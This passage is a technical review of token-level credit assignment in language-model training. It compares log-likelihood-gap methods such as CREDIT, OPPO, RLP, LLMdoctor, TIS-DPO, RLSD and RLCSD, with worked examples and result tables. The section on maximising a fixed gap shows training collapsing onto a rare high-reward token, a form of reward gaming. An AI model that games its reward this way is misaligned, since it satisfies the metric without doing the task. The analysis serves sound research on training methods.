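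Their method, CREDIT, tries to separate generic tokens from those that depend on the question. It takes another question x′ from the same training batch, keeps the response and feedback unchanged, and measures how likely the token would be if the model were answering x′. The corrected score is

gap − λ × log M(v | x′, z, s),

where M is the scoring model and λ is normally 0.1. Suppose feedback raises the probabilities of "import" and "swap" from 0.6 to 0.9, so both have a gap of 0.41. If the model would still write "import" with probability 0.9 under an unrelated question, its score rises only to 0.42. If it would write "swap" with probability 0.01, its score rises to 0.87.

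CREDIT thus favours tokens that are specific to the question, whether or not they are correct. A mistake that makes sense only for this question receives the same bonus as an equally specific insight. The formula also subtracts only the token's log-probability under the other question, not the whole gap that feedback would produce there, so a response gets extra credit for being unlikely under unrelated questions even if the feedback has nothing to do with that.

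The table shows average scores on four sets of science questions and one tool-use test. It also includes averages calculated from Hübotter and colleagues' results on the same tasks after up to five hours of training.

| Experiment and model | Before training | GRPO | SDPO | CREDIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen, Huang and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 47.5% | 58.4% | 66.0% | 67.0% |
| Shen, Huang and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | 30.4% | 54.6% | 63.8% | 68.2% |
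| Hübotter and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | 49.5% | 70.4% | 72.0% | – |
| Hübotter and colleagues, OLMo-3-7B | 30.5% | 63.2% | 68.0% | – |

CREDIT improved on SDPO by 1.0 points with Qwen and 4.4 with OLMo. Most of OLMo's improvement came from biology, which rose from 42.0% to 54.1%, and tool use, which rose from 61.5% to 67.4%. Both tests have margins of error of about 11 points either way. CREDIT with Qwen scored 49.8% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 48.1% for SDPO. The extra pass added only about 1% to training time.

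The large advantage over GRPO is less convincing. Hübotter and colleagues tuned GRPO's settings, and with Qwen their version scored 12 points higher than Shen, Huang and colleagues' version. Against this stronger baseline, SDPO's lead shrinks from 7.6 points to 1.6 with Qwen and from 9.2 to 4.8 with OLMo.

Two further experiments show the limits of the correction. Raising λ above 0.1 steadily reduced accuracy, and averaging over up to 16 unrelated questions was no more reliable than using one. The choice of feedback mattered more. When the scoring prompt included the model's own reasoning but no solution, accuracy on LiveCodeBench reached 57.1% after 35 steps and then fell to 26.7%. Shen, Huang and colleagues suspect that without a solution, the scores became self-referential.

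*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses pointwise mutual information to train a model to write distinguishable responses for different strategy labels. Each prompt contains a numbered label, and training rewards responses that are much more likely under that label than on average across all the labels. Combined with a reward for correct answers, this raised the chance that at least one of several attempts solved a school mathematics problem by about 3% for Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, but lowered it for a smaller reasoning model. Greater variety can help when a model gets several attempts, but the mutual information term rewards distinctive wrong answers as much as distinctive right ones.

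### A running estimate of success

If each gap is a change in the log-odds of success, adding the gaps to the starting log-odds gives the log-odds of success after each token. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) build a training method on this in *OPPO*. They start from the share of correct attempts in the group, adjusted slightly so that it is never exactly 0 or 1. With three correct answers out of eight, the starting estimate is (3 + 1)/(8 + 2) = 0.4. They then add each token's gap to the log-odds, convert the total back to a probability, and use the change in probability as the token's advantage.

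Adding the exact two-sided gap of 1.25 to the log-odds raises the estimate from 0.4 to 0.7, which gives the correct advantage of 0.30. But OPPO has no model of failed attempts, so it uses the model's ordinary token probabilities in place of theirs, which gives the one-sided gap of 0.56. Adding this to the log-odds raises the estimate only to 0.54, and the advantage falls to 0.14. Bayes' rule would instead multiply the success probability by e^0.56 = 1.75, which gives 0.7 without modeling failure. With an imperfect prompt, repeated multiplication could push the estimate above 1, while adding to the log-odds always keeps it between 0 and 1.

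For small gaps, the advantage is approximately V(1 − V) times the gap, where V is the current estimated probability of success. The multiplier is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, and about 0.02 when V is 2% or 98%. Tokens therefore receive the most credit while the outcome still seems uncertain. This scaling addresses a problem with raw gaps, which can stay large long after a solution has become hopeless.

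OPPO overrides the signs of the resulting advantages, making them all positive in a correct response and all negative in an incorrect one, and then rescales them across the group. If the estimates were accurate, this would discard useful information, since a good step can occur in a failed solution. In practice, overriding the signs was essential. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024.

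| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 46.4% |
| SDPO | 48.2% |
| OPPO | 49.5% |
| OPPO without the running estimate | 46.8% |
| OPPO without the fixed direction | 43.0% |
| OPPO with Qwen3-32B as the scoring model | 51.3% |

Without the fixed direction, the reward rose quickly at first but fell after about 150 steps. Li and colleagues attribute this to tokens in incorrect responses that happened to correlate with the correct answer. The results support using the gaps to decide how strongly to adjust each token, but not whether to reward or penalise it.

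OPPO's improvement over GRPO was largest on long responses. For MATH-500 responses of more than 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 62.8%, compared with 52.0% for GRPO, while the two methods were almost equal on responses of up to 256 tokens. But OPPO's estimate of success gets worse as responses get longer. In theory, a response's advantages should add up to its final reward minus the starting estimate, but in a check on 200 responses, the average discrepancy grew steadily with length. OPPO may therefore work well because it gives later tokens less weight, even when its estimate is inaccurate.

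### Rewarding thoughts that predict real text

SDPO puts the feedback in the prompt and scores the response. RLP, the pretraining method from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, reverses this by putting the model's own reasoning, or "thought", in the prompt and scoring the next token of a real document. If the thought raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.5, the thought's reward is ln 2.5 ≈ 0.92.

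RLP avoids the main difficulty with posterior compatibility because it measures the predictability of the real token directly. SDPO infers how predictable the feedback is from a gap in response probabilities, which requires the two predictions to be consistent. RLP's baseline is a slowly updated average of earlier versions of the model, so part of the gap can also come from the difference in weights. RLP compares thoughts the way GRPO compares responses, giving every token in a thought the same advantage, so it doesn't identify which part of the reasoning helped.

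The experiments normally sampled 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens and applied the reward at one randomly chosen position per document. The table shows scores averaged over mathematics and science tests, before and after the same further training on worked solutions and problems whose answers were checked.

| Model and pretraining | Before further training | After further training |
|---|---|---|
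| Qwen3-1.7B, original | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary pretraining | 30.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, ordinary pretraining | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nemotron-Nano-12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

Generating thoughts takes a lot of computation, so Hatamizadeh and colleagues also compared the methods at equal computation. On a separate set of averages, RLP scored 43.4% with 170 million tokens, while ordinary pretraining scored 38.0% with 6 billion. Extra computation alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

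The 12-billion-parameter model's lead fell from 18.5 points to 2.8 after further training. Much of the initial improvement may have come from skills that the later training also teaches, such as reasoning before answering. The remaining lead is good evidence that this kind of gap can be a useful reward. RLP compares each prediction with a token from a real document, so its reward doesn't depend on how the model reacts to a hint about the answer.

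## Turning gaps into rewards or token weights

Raw gaps are hard to train on because they have no upper limit, their typical size varies from response to response, and their sign can disagree with the outcome. Researchers therefore process them in several steps before using them as a reward, as a weight on an outcome-based advantage, or as part of a target distribution for the model to imitate.

### From a raw gap to a usable score

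A method that drops the gap's sign loses the information about which variant favours the token, so it has to get its direction from another source, such as a preference label or an answer checker.

Clamping replaces any gap outside a chosen range with the nearest limit. With an upper limit of 1.5, token C counts about twice as much as token A instead of nearly seven times. Tanh has a similar but gradual effect, compressing all values to between −1 and 1.

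Normalising rescales the gaps within each response, for instance by dividing them by their mean absolute value. This stops responses with large gaps from dominating training, but it also makes each token's score depend on the other tokens. *GEAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) rescales the scores in each response to run from 0 to 1. In a response made up of tokens A, B and C, a scale running from the smallest gap to the largest would give B 0, A 0.24 and C 1. A would score only 0.24 because of C's larger gap, even though P makes A twice as likely as Q does.

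A threshold sets small scores to zero so that noise on hundreds of unimportant tokens doesn't add up. The amount of disagreement between the variants needed to pass the threshold is fixed if the threshold is applied before normalising, but varies between responses if it is applied afterwards.

Centring subtracts the average gap so that the scores average to zero, as advantages do. If Q writes the text, the average gap is −0.185, and subtracting it gives A a score of 0.88, B −0.38 and C 4.79. When a score scales only its own token's update, centring leaves the average update unchanged, because adding the same amount to every candidate at a position favours none of them. Centring matters more when training adds up the scores over the rest of the response, because without it, at an average of −0.185 per token, a model could improve its total by stopping sooner.

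### LLMdoctor's reward

Shen and colleagues score each response in the preference dataset with their helpful and LazyBot prompts, drop the sign of the gaps, and compute

Sₜ = tanh(|gₜ| / (τ × mean absolute gap in the response)), with τ = 0.5.

They set scores of 0.5 or less to zero and take the sign of each reward from the preference label.

| Token's gap, relative to the mean | Score | Reward in a preferred response |
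|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.46 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A token passes the threshold once its gap reaches 0.27 times the mean gap, and a token with an average gap scores 0.96, so the rewards are close to all or nothing. This limits the influence of extreme tokens, although one very large gap can still raise the mean enough to push others below the threshold. Shen and colleagues describe the rewards as sparse, but whether they are sparse depends on how the gaps are distributed. If a tenth of the tokens had gaps of 1 and the rest had gaps of 0.01, only that tenth would pass. If the gaps followed an exponential distribution, about 76% would pass.

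Like other kinds of rescaling, dividing by the mean removes information about how much the variants disagreed. A response whose tokens have almost the same likelihoods under both prompts gives as strong a training signal as one whose token likelihoods differ sharply.

Dropping the sign causes a separate problem. Suppose a preferred response ends with a vague line that LazyBot is much more likely to write than the helpful variant. Its tokens have large absolute gaps, so they receive rewards close to 1, just like the tokens of a useful example. In a rejected response, an accurate detail is penalised even though the helpful variant is more likely to write it. The preference label can't correct either mistake because it applies to the whole response.

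### Training and testing the guide model

Shen and colleagues use the rewards to train a separate guide model, which they call the doctor. It steers the original model, the patient, while the patient's weights stay fixed. The training method comes from generative flow networks, which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Each partial response s has a flow F(s) = R(s) × V(s). R(s) is a positive weight based on the token rewards so far, and V(s) is a value that the doctor learns. For any earlier point m and later point n in a response, training pushes the doctor towards

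log F(sₙ) − log F(sₘ) = sum of the doctor's log-probabilities for the tokens in between.

A second term in the loss pushes V higher after tokens with better rewards than after tokens with worse ones.

Shen and colleagues argue that this greatly expands the preference signal, because a response of 100 tokens contains 5,050 such stretches. But if the condition holds for every single token, it also holds for every longer stretch, so the longer stretches add no information about which tokens are good. The flow at the end of the response must also be fixed. Otherwise, any doctor can satisfy the condition exactly by setting V(s) to its own probability of writing s, divided by R(s). The proof that the doctor samples responses in proportion to their rewards fixes this final flow, but the training loss as written doesn't.

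The patient model generates text by multiplying its probability for each token by the doctor model's probability raised to the power 0.8, then rescaling the results to sum to one. If the patient assigns two tokens equal probability and the doctor assigns the first four times the probability of the second, the first gets about 75% of their combined probability.

Shen and colleagues tested LLMdoctor on 300 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge and ties counting as half a win. It scored 61.0% against DPO and 62.1% against GenARM, the strongest earlier guidance method in their comparison. They also removed parts of the system and repeated the comparison with DPO.

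| Version | Score against DPO | Diversity of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.0% | 0.47 |
| Without the extra loss on V | 58.2% | 0.43 |
| Without the threshold | 56.6% | 0.46 |
| Without the flow condition | 53.2% | 0.34 |
| Doctor trained by regression to predict the gaps | 52.8% | 0.25 |

With 300 prompts, the margin of error is about 5 points either way. The lead over DPO is larger than that, but the 4.4-point drop from removing the threshold could be noise. The judge is also instructed to consider depth and detail, which LazyBot's rules discourage, so part of the lead may come from longer answers. On a separate benchmark that corrects for length, a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter doctor scored 82.5%, compared with 82.0% for the same 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO.

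No ablation replaces the gap with another importance score, such as surprisal, or with random scores. The regression version is the closest to such a test, but it also changes the training method. The results therefore support the whole system but don't show that the gap selects better tokens than a simpler score would. Shen and colleagues varied the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that 0.5 worked best. Those thresholds correspond to gaps between 5% and 74% of the mean, so they never tried keeping only the tokens with above-average gaps.

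### Weighting tokens in preference pairs

Liu and colleagues keep the sign and don't normalise. In TIS-DPO, the weight of a token is

wₜ = exp(μ × gₜ), with gₜ clamped between −0.5 and 1.5,

where μ is 1 in preferred responses and −1 in rejected ones. The weight comes from the pair of contrasting variants and multiplies the token's implicit reward in DPO's loss. Training on a preferred response then concentrates on tokens that the positive variant favours, and training on a rejected response concentrates on tokens that the negative variant favours.

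The table applies both methods to the running example. The LLMdoctor rewards assume a response made up of just these three tokens.

| Token | Gap | LLMdoctor reward, preferred / rejected | TIS-DPO weight, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | +0.61 / −0.61 | 2.00 / 0.50 |
| B | −0.56 | +0.52 / −0.52 | 0.61 / 1.65 |
| C | 4.61 | +1.00 / −1.00 | 4.48 / 0.22 |

LLMdoctor treats A and B almost alike. TIS-DPO gives A more than three times B's weight in a preferred response and less than a third of B's weight in a rejected one.

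Liu and colleagues justify the weights by imagining an ideal dataset in which every token has the same expected reward. They treat the real dataset as a skewed sample from it and use the weights to correct the skew. This correction is exact only if the gap equals the token's true reward, which the method needs to establish.

Trained pairs also beat opposed prompts on Anthropic-HH, the dataset Shen and colleagues use. With weights from the DPO-trained pair, 92.6% of LLaMA2-7B's answers were safe, compared with 56.7% for plain DPO and 71.2% for PPO, the best of the other baselines. With Mistral-7B, GPT-4 preferred the answers over those from plain DPO 85.4% of the time when the weights came from the DPO-trained pair, but only 47.6% of the time when they came from opposed prompts. LLMdoctor also relies on prompts, though its prompts and training method are different.

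Besides picking out tokens, the clamp may shift training towards raising the probability of preferred responses, because it caps weights at about 4.5 in those responses but at 1.65 in rejected ones. Liu and colleagues report that the reward of preferred responses rose during training, whereas it fell under DPO. But their version of this reward includes the weights, so the two rewards aren't directly comparable. Their control set every weight to 1 in both kinds of response, so it can't separate the effect of choosing tokens from the effect of the unequal caps.

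### Letting the outcome set the direction

In reinforcement learning, an answer checker can supply the direction. Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distilled RLVR*, argue that the direction of an update must be reliable but can be sparse, while its size benefits from as much detail as possible. In their method, RLSD, P is the model with the correct final answer in its prompt and Q is the same model without it. Each token's GRPO advantage is multiplied by

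(1 − λ) + λ × e^(±g), with e^(±g) clamped between 0.8 and 1.2.

The exponent is g in a correct response and −g in an incorrect one, so tokens the answer supports receive more credit for a success and less blame for a failure. The multiplier is always positive, so the gap can't turn a reward into a penalty.

RLSD averaged 56.2% on five benchmarks that combine images and text, compared with 53.9% for GRPO and 52.5% for distillation alone. Under the published algorithm, λ falls from 0.5 to zero over the first 50 of 200 training steps, so the log-likelihood gap can change a token's advantage by at most 10% at the start and not at all in the last 150 steps. The gain is surprisingly large for such a small adjustment, but one of the paper's formulas omits λ, so the actual adjustments may have been larger. Shuffling the multipliers among the tokens of each response would show whether it matters which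 tokens receive them.

Pan and colleagues did not reproduce the gain in mathematics. In their experiments, RLSD scored 0.9 to 2.8 points below GRPO on all four models. They gave RLSD full solutions instead of final answers, which may have made the gaps reflect more changes in style.

GEAR also multiplies the advantage by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, but it can share one multiplier across a whole passage. A passage begins where the model departs clearly from its answer-informed predictions and ends when its uncertainty reaches 1.5 times its starting level. With Qwen3-4B, GEAR scored 73.9% on its mathematics test, against 67.6% for GRPO. When Li, Huang and colleagues applied the gaps to individual tokens instead, the score was only 68.3%. They found that large departures often fall on words such as "So" and "But", where a new line of reasoning starts, so a multiplier on that word alone doesn't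 reweight the reasoning that follows. The improvement was sensitive to the settings, with the score falling to 69.3% when they raised either the departure threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 or the uncertainty limit from 1.5 to 1.7.

When every response in a group fails, the GRPO advantage is zero. Multiplying it by the gap leaves it at zero, but adding the gap still changes the model, in a direction that no outcome has confirmed. *Using Experience Twice* keeps this influence small with a default coefficient of 0.01, so even token C's gap adds only 0.05. The paper still reports a success rate on simulated household tasks 12.1 percentage points higher than GRPO's with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, and 3.4 points higher with a 4-billion-parameter one.

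*On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (2026) introduces OPDVR, a stricter method that keeps positive gaps in responses the checker marks correct and negative gaps in those it marks incorrect, and sets the rest to zero. The paper proves that this prevents a token's update from opposing the update that the outcome alone would give, which happens in plain distillation whenever the gap and the outcome disagree.

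RLCSD, from Pan and colleagues, adds a bounded version of the two-sided gap to the GRPO advantage:

rₜ = 0.5 × tanh(gₜ / 1.3).

It ignores adjustments smaller than 0.02, which correspond to gaps below about 0.05, so 20% to 30% of tokens receive an adjustment. If an adjustment would reverse the sign of the advantage, the advantage becomes zero.

The next table applies these rules to the group of eight responses with two correct answers.

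| Method | A, B, C in a correct response | A, B, C in an incorrect response |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.73, 1.73, 1.73 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| RLSD, first step | 1.91, 1.56, 1.91 | −0.52, −0.64, −0.52 |
| *Using Experience Twice* | 1.74, 1.73, 1.78 | −0.57, −0.58, −0.53 |
| RLCSD | 1.98, 1.53, 2.23 | −0.33, −0.78, −0.08 |
| OPDVR | 0.69, 0, 4.61 | 0, −0.56, 0 |

RLCSD nearly cancels the penalty on token C in an incorrect response, because the context with the correct solution strongly supports C. OPDVR protects the direction of each token's update but not its size, so C dominates the update on the correct response.

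Researchers also disagree about which tokens should receive the larger updates. *Tailoring Teaching to Aptitude* (2026) objects that earlier methods vary the strength of the informed model's influence but not its direction, and uses the model's uncertainty at each token to choose the direction as well. *Rebellious Student* (2026) proposes reversing the signal to encourage exploration.

### Results for RLCSD

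Pan and colleagues compared the methods on three sets of competition mathematics problems and on logic puzzles. The table shows average percentages.

| Model | Maths: untrained | GRPO | RLSD | RLCSD | Logic: untrained | GRPO | RLSD | RLCSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 51.9 | 55.1 | 52.3 | 56.5 | 47.6 | 53.1 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.5 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 78.4 | 60.1 | 63.1 | 66.8 | 68.2 |
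| Qwen3-8B | 76.6 | 78.6 | 77.7 | 79.1 | 59.6 | 66.0 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 77.3 | 79.0 | 78.1 | 79.1 | 56.2 | 61.2 | 59.2 | 66.1 |

RLCSD had the best average in every case. It beat GRPO by 3.3 to 7.4 points on logic but by only 0.1 to 1.4 on mathematics, where two of the three test sets have just 30 problems each.

Part of the gain may come from how RLCSD averages the loss. It averages adjusted and unadjusted tokens separately, then adds the two averages, with a weight of 0.5 on the adjusted tokens. If a quarter of the tokens are adjusted, each of them counts 1.5 times as much as an unadjusted token, even before the size of the adjustment is included. With a single average over all tokens, Qwen3-4B's scores fell to 76.4% on mathematics and 63.4% on logic, close to GRPO's. RLCSD therefore needs the extra emphasis on tokens with larger gaps to keep its lead over GRPO. Giving the same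 emphasis to randomly chosen tokens would test whether the gap is a good way to choose them.

The checker was also essential. When Pan and colleagues used only the two-sided gap as the advantage, Qwen3-4B scored 75.7% on mathematics, barely above the untrained model, and 62.4% on logic.

### What happens when training maximises a fixed gap

Suppose P and Q stay fixed and the signed gap is the only reward. In the running example, the average reward is 0.196 if the model copies P, but 4.61 if it always writes token C. The best strategy is therefore to always write C, even though its probability is only 1 in 1,000 under P and 1 in 100,000 under Q. The model would rarely sample C early in training, but a real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, and many of them could have a tiny probability and a large gap.

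A KL penalty for moving away from Q limits this. If β is the weight of the penalty, the formula for the best trade-off between reward and drift gives a model whose probabilities are proportional to

Q × (P/Q)^k, where k = 1/β.

| k | β | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no reward | 30% | 70% | 0.001% |
| 1 | 1 | 60% | 39.9% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 78.6% | 14.9% | 6.5% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 19.2% | 1.0% | 79.8% |
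| 4 | 0.25 | 0.5% | below 0.01% | 99.5% |

At k = 1, the result is P. At k = 2, the model mostly writes A, which might look like an improvement if A is the better token. At k = 3, it mostly writes C. Moderate optimisation can therefore give good results even when slightly more would ruin them.

Clamping delays the problem without removing it. If gaps can't exceed 1.5, token C's probability stays below 0.1% at k = 3 but reaches 9.6% at k = 10 and 86% at k = 15. C still has the highest score, so a weak enough penalty makes it the most likely token. Using the absolute gap causes another problem, because a token that only Q is likely to generate can then have the highest reward.

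LLMdoctor's last step avoids this weakness because it multiplies the patient's probabilities by the doctor's, instead of taking a ratio of the two. A token to which the doctor assigns a very low probability becomes less likely. But Shen and colleagues prove that as the strength of the doctor's guidance grows, the patient ends up always producing the doctor's most likely token. In their tests, performance peaked at a strength of 0.8 and fell at higher values.

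### Distillation and plausibility cut-offs

Distillation trains a model to match P. It can also use a gap as the reward for each token, but this gap is between P and the current model, so it changes during training. If the model came to write token C 6.5% of the time, its gap from P on that token would be log(0.001/0.065) = −4.2, and training would lower the token's probability again. Once the model matches P, every gap is zero. Distillation is therefore equivalent to maximising the fixed gap with a penalty weight of 1.

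Matching P is safe only if P is a good model to copy, and it may be impossible if P's prompt contains privileged context that the student lacks. Yang and colleagues show that, under the usual loss, the best the student can do is match P's average over the contexts that might accompany the question. Suppose the answer could be 12 or 15, the student has no reason to favor either, and P writes whichever answer is in its prompt 98% of the time. The ideal student writes each answer half the time, so it doesn't reproduce P's confidence. In practice, they found that their distilled model began to refer to a "reference solution" that wasn't in its prompt.

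Some methods combine distillation with an outcome reward. *Self-Distilled Policy Gradient* (2026) keeps the full-vocabulary distillation loss and adds outcome training, while *Teach Me After You Learn It* (2026) takes the direction of the update from the outcome and token-level detail from self-distillation. Combining the two doesn't always help. When Yang and colleagues added a distillation loss to GRPO, the average score fell from 53.9% to 52.9%.

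Distillation can also use a target that deliberately goes beyond P. To use their two-sided gap in distillation, Pan and colleagues replace the target with a distribution proportional to Q × (P/Q)^(1 + α), where P is conditioned on a correct solution, Q is conditioned on an incorrect one, and α ≥ 0. This is the table's formula with k = 1 + α. A small α strengthens the contrast between the two solutions, but a large α could make a rare token the most likely one in the target.

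Contrastive decoding chooses tokens by the gap between a large and a small model, so it has to handle rare tokens. It applies a plausibility cut-off, considering only tokens whose probability under the large model is at least a set fraction, typically one tenth, of the most likely token's probability. With P as the large model, the cut-off in the running example is 0.06. Token C falls far below it, which leaves A with the largest gap. A training method could similarly set the gap to zero for tokens below the cut-off. This would stop C from having the largest gap, but it would also zero the gap for any rare token that was the right choice.

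## Checking whether the score separates right answers from wrong ones

Before training on a score, one can check whether it is higher for correct responses than for incorrect ones. This takes little compute. One samples several responses to each question, marks them with an answer checker, averages the token scores over each response, and compares the averages for correct and incorrect responses. Nguyen and colleagues make this the first of three checks. The second is whether the feedback in the scoring prompt describes the response being scored, and the third is how the training loss uses the score.

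### Measuring the separation

The usual measure is the AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct response scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. With three correct and five incorrect responses, there are 15 pairs. If the correct response scores higher in 12 of them, the AUC is 0.8.

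The score to average is the one used in training, after any clamping and centring but before it is combined with the outcome. LLMdoctor's rewards, for example, take their sign from the preference label, so they would separate preferred from rejected responses perfectly even if the gaps were random.

Response length can make a useless score look good. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) finds that length alone predicts correctness on MATH-500 with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.93 across eight models. A score that merely drifts downwards in long responses would therefore appear to detect errors. To adjust for this, one can fit a straight line predicting the score from length and compute the AUC on the residuals. This can overcorrect if mistakes make responses longer.

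Pooling responses to different questions can also mislead. A score that is merely higher on easy questions will separate correct from incorrect responses in the pooled data, even if it can't separate them within a single question. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) gives a similar example from predicting which AI agents will solve which tasks. Giving every task the average difficulty of its benchmark produced an AUC of 0.81, although this can't rank any two tasks in the same benchmark. Comparing only responses to the same question, as GRPO does, removes the effect of differences between questions.

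These choices may partly explain why published results disagree. In *token verification mirage*, Chi (2026) notes that reported AUCs for token-level signals such as entropy and log-probability range from 0.55 to over 0.80, and asks how much of that variation comes from the evaluation protocol.

### A score that failed on competition mathematics

Nguyen and colleagues trained gpt-oss-20b on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2025. For each response, a separate judge model read the problem, the reference solution, the response and the checker's verdict, then wrote one helpful explanation and one plausible but incorrect one. The score was the two-sided gap between the contexts containing these explanations, centred and bounded.

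The score's AUC was 0.505, with a 95% interval of 0.483 to 0.524. After adjustment for length, the AUC was 0.474, which means the score tended to rank incorrect responses slightly higher. Yet an external judge given the same inputs picked the better of two solutions in 51 of 54 cases, or 94%. The inputs therefore contained enough information to tell good solutions from bad ones, but the token probabilities didn't separate them. The judge was a different model, so this doesn't show that gpt-oss-20b could have picked the better solution itself.

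They then added the score to the outcome advantage in five ways. The first three limited each token's adjustment to 0.5 and kept it from reversing the direction set by the outcome. The last two also used a KL correction towards a reference model.

| Training signal | Accuracy on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Outcome only | 64.2% |
| Outcome and score, with less weight where the model is confident | 33.9% |
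| Outcome and score, with gaps clamped to ±2 | 27.5% |
| Outcome and score, with both changes | 30.0% |
| Outcome and score, with the full KL correction | 24.2% |
| Outcome and score, with part of the KL correction | 25.0% |

Each result comes from a single training run, but all five runs finished at least 30 points below outcome-only training, so luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Unfinished answers don't explain it either, because the outcome-only model hit the length limit on 23.3% of its responses, compared with at most 4.2% for the others.

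The third check suggests some possible reasons. In a separate run without some of these restrictions, 57% to 71% of the total absolute token advantage fell on the 10% of tokens where the model was most uncertain. Nguyen and colleagues also prove that keeping the sign and total of the advantages isn't enough to preserve the update. For example, if two independent choices contribute equally to the outcome, training should push each by 0.125. Weights of 1.9 and 0.1 still average one, but they change the pushes to 0.2375 and 0.0125, which is an improvement only if the first choice should get the extra weight.

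### A score that passed on biology questions

In the second setting, they trained Qwen3-8B on biology questions with SDPO, the self-distillation method from Hübotter and colleagues. The privileged context was one sentence giving the correct answer.

| | Thinking disabled | Thinking enabled |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before training | 31.5% | 26.3% |
| Accuracy after training | 58.3% | 54.3% |
| AUC, raw score | 0.92 | 0.81 |
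| AUC, centred score | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| AUC within questions, raw score | 0.83 | 0.71 |

The score separated correct from incorrect responses, and accuracy rose by 27 to 28 points. But the contrast with AIME is smaller than it appears from the headline figures of 0.81 and 0.92. The AIME score was centred, so its 0.505 should be compared with 0.63 and 0.75.

Nguyen and colleagues also used different baselines for the two training results. They compared the score with outcome-only training on AIME, but with the untrained model on biology. Hübotter and colleagues compared a similar setup, in which the context was usually one of the model's own correct attempts, with outcome-only training on biology. Within five hours of training, Qwen3-8B reached 56.8% with SDPO and 59.9% with GRPO, the outcome-only method. The biology result might therefore not count as a success if it were judged against outcome-only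 training, as the AIME result was.

Almost everything else differed as well, including the model, the subject, the training method, and whether the gap was one-sided or two-sided. The context may matter most. If the prompt gives the answer, a response that ends in that answer gets a large gap on its last few tokens. A gap of 5 on one token adds 0.05 to the average for a 100-token response but only 0.0005 for a 10,000-token response. The AIME explanations, by contrast, hid selected values so that the model couldn't copy them. The high AUC on biology may therefore partly duplicate the answer checker's result without showing which reasoning was good.

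Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, found a similar pattern in mathematics. They trained a simple classifier to predict correctness from about sixty summaries of the gaps in each response. Its AUC was 0.69 to 0.85 when the scoring prompt contained only the final answer, but 0.57 to 0.65 when it contained a full solution, which includes the answer. That was no better than with a solution to an unrelated problem. A full solution may pull the model towards one particular derivation, so that correct responses that take another route lose their advantage over incorrect ones.

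### Does the AUC predict the training result?

Even if the AUC were unrelated to training results, the two would rank a pair of cases in the same order half the time by chance. Other studies provide more evidence, although they measure somewhat different scores.

The average of RLCSD's two-sided gap had the right sign in about 99% of correct responses and over 92% of incorrect ones, so its AUC is at least 0.91 if both shares hold in the same setting. Yet training on this gap alone barely improved the model, so a high AUC does not guarantee that training on a score will help much.

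Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the opposite combination, in which training helped even though the score's AUC was close to 0.5 in most settings. The score was the KL divergence between a model given a worked solution and the model in training. Training improved the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models by 5.7 to 10.7 points on new problems. The gain was larger, 16.0 to 22.7 points, when the scoring model did not have the solution. In both cases, the scoring model had thinking mode on while the model in training had it off, which probably accounts for most of the gain. Qiu and Agarwal call the AUC "a coarse diagnostic rather than a necessary condition" for useful learning. Their measure also has no sign, so it could miss a difference that a signed gap would show.

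Results are also mixed for gaps between separate models. *DiffGate* (2026) finds that the average disagreement between an 8-billion-parameter model and a 1.7-billion-parameter one has an AUC of 0.50 on MATH-500 and 0.49 on DeepMath, another mathematics dataset. *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation* (2026) averages the signed difference in probability rather than log-probability, and reports AUCs of 0.69 and 0.70 for two teachers on AIME 2024. These AUCs have a margin of error of roughly 0.15 either way, because only 17 of the 120 responses were correct. They were also calculated by pooling responses to different questions.

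The result can reverse even when the model and context stay the same. Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, scored Qwen3-1.7B's responses with a complete reasoning trace in the prompt. Correct responses had higher average gaps than incorrect responses to the same problem when the responses were short, but lower average gaps when they were long and written with thinking enabled. Training on the short responses improved the model and training on the long ones made it worse, although the share of each response used in training also changed. The check therefore has to use the kind of response that training will use.

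### What a score needs to stand in for action value

Nguyen and colleagues also state exactly when a score d can replace the action value. At each position s there must be an offset a(s) and a positive scale b(s) such that, for every candidate token v,

d(s, v) = a(s) + b(s) × action value of v.

The offset and scale may change from one position to the next, but not between candidate tokens at the same position. Their earlier example, with action values of 0, 1 and 2 and scores of 0, 1 and 4, breaks this rule. Suppose training moves 10 percentage points of probability from the middle token to the other two, split equally. The expected outcome stays the same, but the average score rises by 0.1, so training would reward a change that brings no improvement.

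Few scores could meet this condition. Even the ideal two-sided gap generally fails it, because the gap measures a change in log-odds rather than in probability. A score that fails it can still be useful. If a score ranks the tokens at a position correctly, an update that multiplies each token's probability by a factor that grows with its score will raise the expected outcome at that position or leave it unchanged, as long as the model continues as before.

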